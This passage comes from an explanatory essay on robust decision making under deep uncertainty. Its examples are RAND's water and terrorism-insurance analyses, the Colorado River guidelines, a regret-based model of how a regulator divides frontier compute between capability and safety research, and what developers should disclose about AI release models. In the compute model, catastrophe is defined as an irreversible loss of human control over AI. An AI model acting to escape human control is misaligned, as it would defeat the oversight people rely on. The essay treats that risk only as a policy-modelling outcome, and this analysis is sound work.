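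In 2007, RAND applied the method to the long-range plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California. The plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and ignored climate change. The analysts ran it through 200 cases and found that it failed in about 120, counting it as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

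Six factors were uncertain, but most failures occurred when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imported water by more than expected. The plan did reasonably well if any one of these was missing. When the analysts let the agency check its supplies every five years and respond to a growing gap, failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this adaptive plan with some extra recycling and storage, which reduced failures to 25. These are counts of model runs, so they do not show that the plan has worked in practice or that its chance of failure is 25 in 200.

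A second application concerned a single assumption about federal terrorism insurance. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When the programme came up for renewal in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without the programme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack.

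RAND varied that payment from nothing to the whole loss, along with 16 other inputs, and found that the programme saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed the programme. Lempert and colleagues say their analysis played a significant part in the debate, though they are describing their own work. Like the bioterrorism assessment, the official estimates were flawed because they left out how someone would react.

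The most ambitious recent application is to the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people and whose operating rules expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (January 2026) describes how the agency tested each alternative set of rules in 1,200 futures, combining 400 sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs. The agency defined robustness as the percentage of futures in which an alternative meets a stated goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month.

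One alternative was likely to miss that goal if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over a decade. The worst decade on record, from 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Officials could therefore see that the alternative would probably fail if those conditions recurred, without having to agree on how likely that was.

Despite the analysis, the seven states on the river could not agree on who should use less water. They remained divided after the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) warned in July that, in critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. In August, the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) set broad limits for ten years and left the specific rules to guidelines that the department expects to issue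 every two years. Robust decision making tends to favour adaptive plans like this one, but the department also needed flexibility because negotiations had failed, so the outcome is weak evidence for the method.

The running example is simple enough to search by hand. Let p be the probability of danger and n the share of the harm that is new. Public release earns 6 more than limited access if the model is safe and loses 90n more if it is dangerous, so it is the worse choice when

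90 × n × p > 6 × (1 − p)

At a 5% probability of danger, this never happens. At 10%, it happens if more than 60% of the harm is new, and at 20%, the threshold falls to 27%. People who disagree about the probability of danger and the share of harm that is new can use this condition to see whether their disagreement affects the choice.

Robust decision making still requires somebody to define success. If the developer wants an expected value of at least 2, limited access succeeds with or without substitutes, while public release succeeds only with them. Raising the goal to at least 5 is enough to reverse the ranking, because public release still succeeds with substitutes and limited access fails in both cases. Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds also gives each future equal weight, so the way the analyst samples them can affect the ranking.

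### Thirteen ways safety research might work

The economist Li Gan applies the regret rule to AI in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In the model, a regulator divides a developer's computing power between capability research, safety research and customers during a period of rapid progress. The regulator wants to minimize the probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but must limit customers' losses and the delay to progress. It must commit to fixed shares before it knows how well safety research works.

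Gan considers 13 possible "technologies", meaning descriptions of how safety research works. One is the standard case, nine change a single feature, and three combine several adverse or unusual features. In some, safety research is less productive or its findings apply poorly to stronger models. In others, danger continues after the period ends, or safety research also speeds up capability research, which Gan calls spillover. For each technology θ, the computer finds the lowest probability of catastrophe, P*(θ), that a fully informed regulator could achieve with fixed shares. The regulator then chooses the shares d that achieve

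min over d of max over θ of [P(d, θ) − P*(θ)]

The answer depends on whether customers can use the computing power freed when capability research ends. The table shows the results when customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the period.

| | Customers can use it | Customers cannot use it |
|---|---|---|
| Share for capability research | 50% | 41% |
| Share for safety research | 14.5% | 14% |
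| Share for customers | 35.5% | 45% |
| Largest regret | 5.90 points | 4.86 points |
| Largest regret without spillover | 0.00 points | 0.15 points |

Without spillover, committing early causes almost no regret, because nearly the same shares are best however productive safety research is. Spillover causes most of the regret because it reduces the sacrifice that safety research requires, so a regulator who knew about it would choose more safety research. When customers can use the freed computing power, learning whether spillover exists would reduce the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, but learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

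A choice with little regret can still carry a large risk. In the standard case, the chosen shares leave a 58% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan takes the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If danger continues at full strength after the period ends, the chance is 99.25%, yet the regret is zero because no available shares do better. Measuring regret in percentage points also gives such cases little influence on the choice, because every option leaves a chance of catastrophe close to 100%.

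All 13 technologies share assumptions about how danger rises with capability, how quickly extra spending on safety brings diminishing returns, how customers value services, and how much of the computing power customers receive after the period ends. The model also has only one developer, with a fixed deadline in place of a rival. Gan tests several of these assumptions separately, and they can change the advice substantially. For example, if customers' benefits from extra service diminish faster than in the standard case, the best fixed share for capability research can fall from 50% to 38%, even when customers can use the freed computing power. Comparing the 13 technologies therefore tests the advice only against uncertainty about safety research, not about the rest of the model.

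A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines when a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of at most a year. In its main scenario, the regulator can make this promise only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the fitted estimate, and nobody has measured its productivity in these terms. Like the speed-limit theorem, the promise covers only the possibilities the model includes.

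### What a published release model should disclose

If a developer publishes a decision model, readers need to know which structural choices produced its advice. A short disclosure for the running example could look like this.

| Choice | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Decision maker and options | One developer; public release, limited access or hold. A safeguarded service would do better on average at even odds. |
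| Baseline | Uncertain. Without a test, public release beats limited access if substitutes have more than a 44% chance. |
| Reversibility and learning | The developer chooses once and learns nothing from use. |
| Decision rule | Highest expected value. The worst-case rule gives different advice depending on the zero. |
| Evidence that would change the choice | A flagged test result. |
| Left out | Reactions by rivals and misusers, and models that pass the test but become dangerous later. |

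The developer should also report the structures it tried that reversed the advice. Otherwise it could build several models and publish only the one that favours release.

The Bureau of Reclamation's appendix is a good precedent. In it, the agency explains why it chose its measure of robustness over others, how it set thresholds, and how accurately the search had to predict success. The agency also built a website where outsiders can design operating rules and set their own goals. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies, and the site had helped shape one of the official alternatives.

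Disclosure is more useful if someone independent checks the model. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues, 2025) describes British rules that require banks to keep an inventory of their models and have a separate team challenge them. Regulators strengthened such rules after the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks had relied on sophisticated models that handled extreme events badly.

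The paper's example shows how to disclose an unrealistic assumption. It uses an influence diagram to compare human inspectors with an AI system that checks X-ray images of welds, and assumes that the inspectors never make mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues state that this assumption is unrealistic and makes the comparison harder for the AI system. Readers can then see which way the assumption biases the result, which a list of assumptions alone would not show.

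### When to stop adding structures

One objection to all these methods is that the work never ends, because every model leaves something out and a critic can always propose another structure. Under the worst-case and regret rules, adding a single bad enough scenario can decide whether to release. An opponent of release can add a larger catastrophe, and a supporter can add a reckless rival whom only an early release would stop.

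When someone proposes a different structure for the model, a developer can calculate how likely that structure would have to be to change its choice. Suppose the developer starts with even odds on substitutes, no test and the three original options, and a critic adds a probability r that the harm is ten times larger and all new. Public release is then worth 3.5(1 − r) − 91r, and limited access is worth 3.05(1 − r) − 6.4r. Limited access is the best option when r is between about 0.5% and 32%. Above 32%, holding is better.

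If a possibility would overturn public release at a probability of only 0.5%, the developer can hardly dismiss it. But if the developer has chosen limited access, it can reasonably stop arguing about whether the probability is 2% or 10%. This test gives the developer a reason to stop refining a particular structure, but the developer cannot apply it to structures that nobody has proposed.

Some analysts recommend plans that leave room to respond to events the model leaves out. Shachter (2013), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, proposes a way to value flexibility that tries to compensate for uncertainty the analyst did not anticipate or model. Gutfraind (2023), in *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, notes that engineers and public planners often rely on robust design and contingency plans, which need no precise forecasts.

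Flexibility has drawbacks, and someone must still judge how much is worth having. Limited access gives up some of the benefits of public release, and a service that the developer can switch off is less useful to a hospital that needs to run the model privately. Being able to switch the service off also helps only if the developer notices the problem in time and is willing to act on it.
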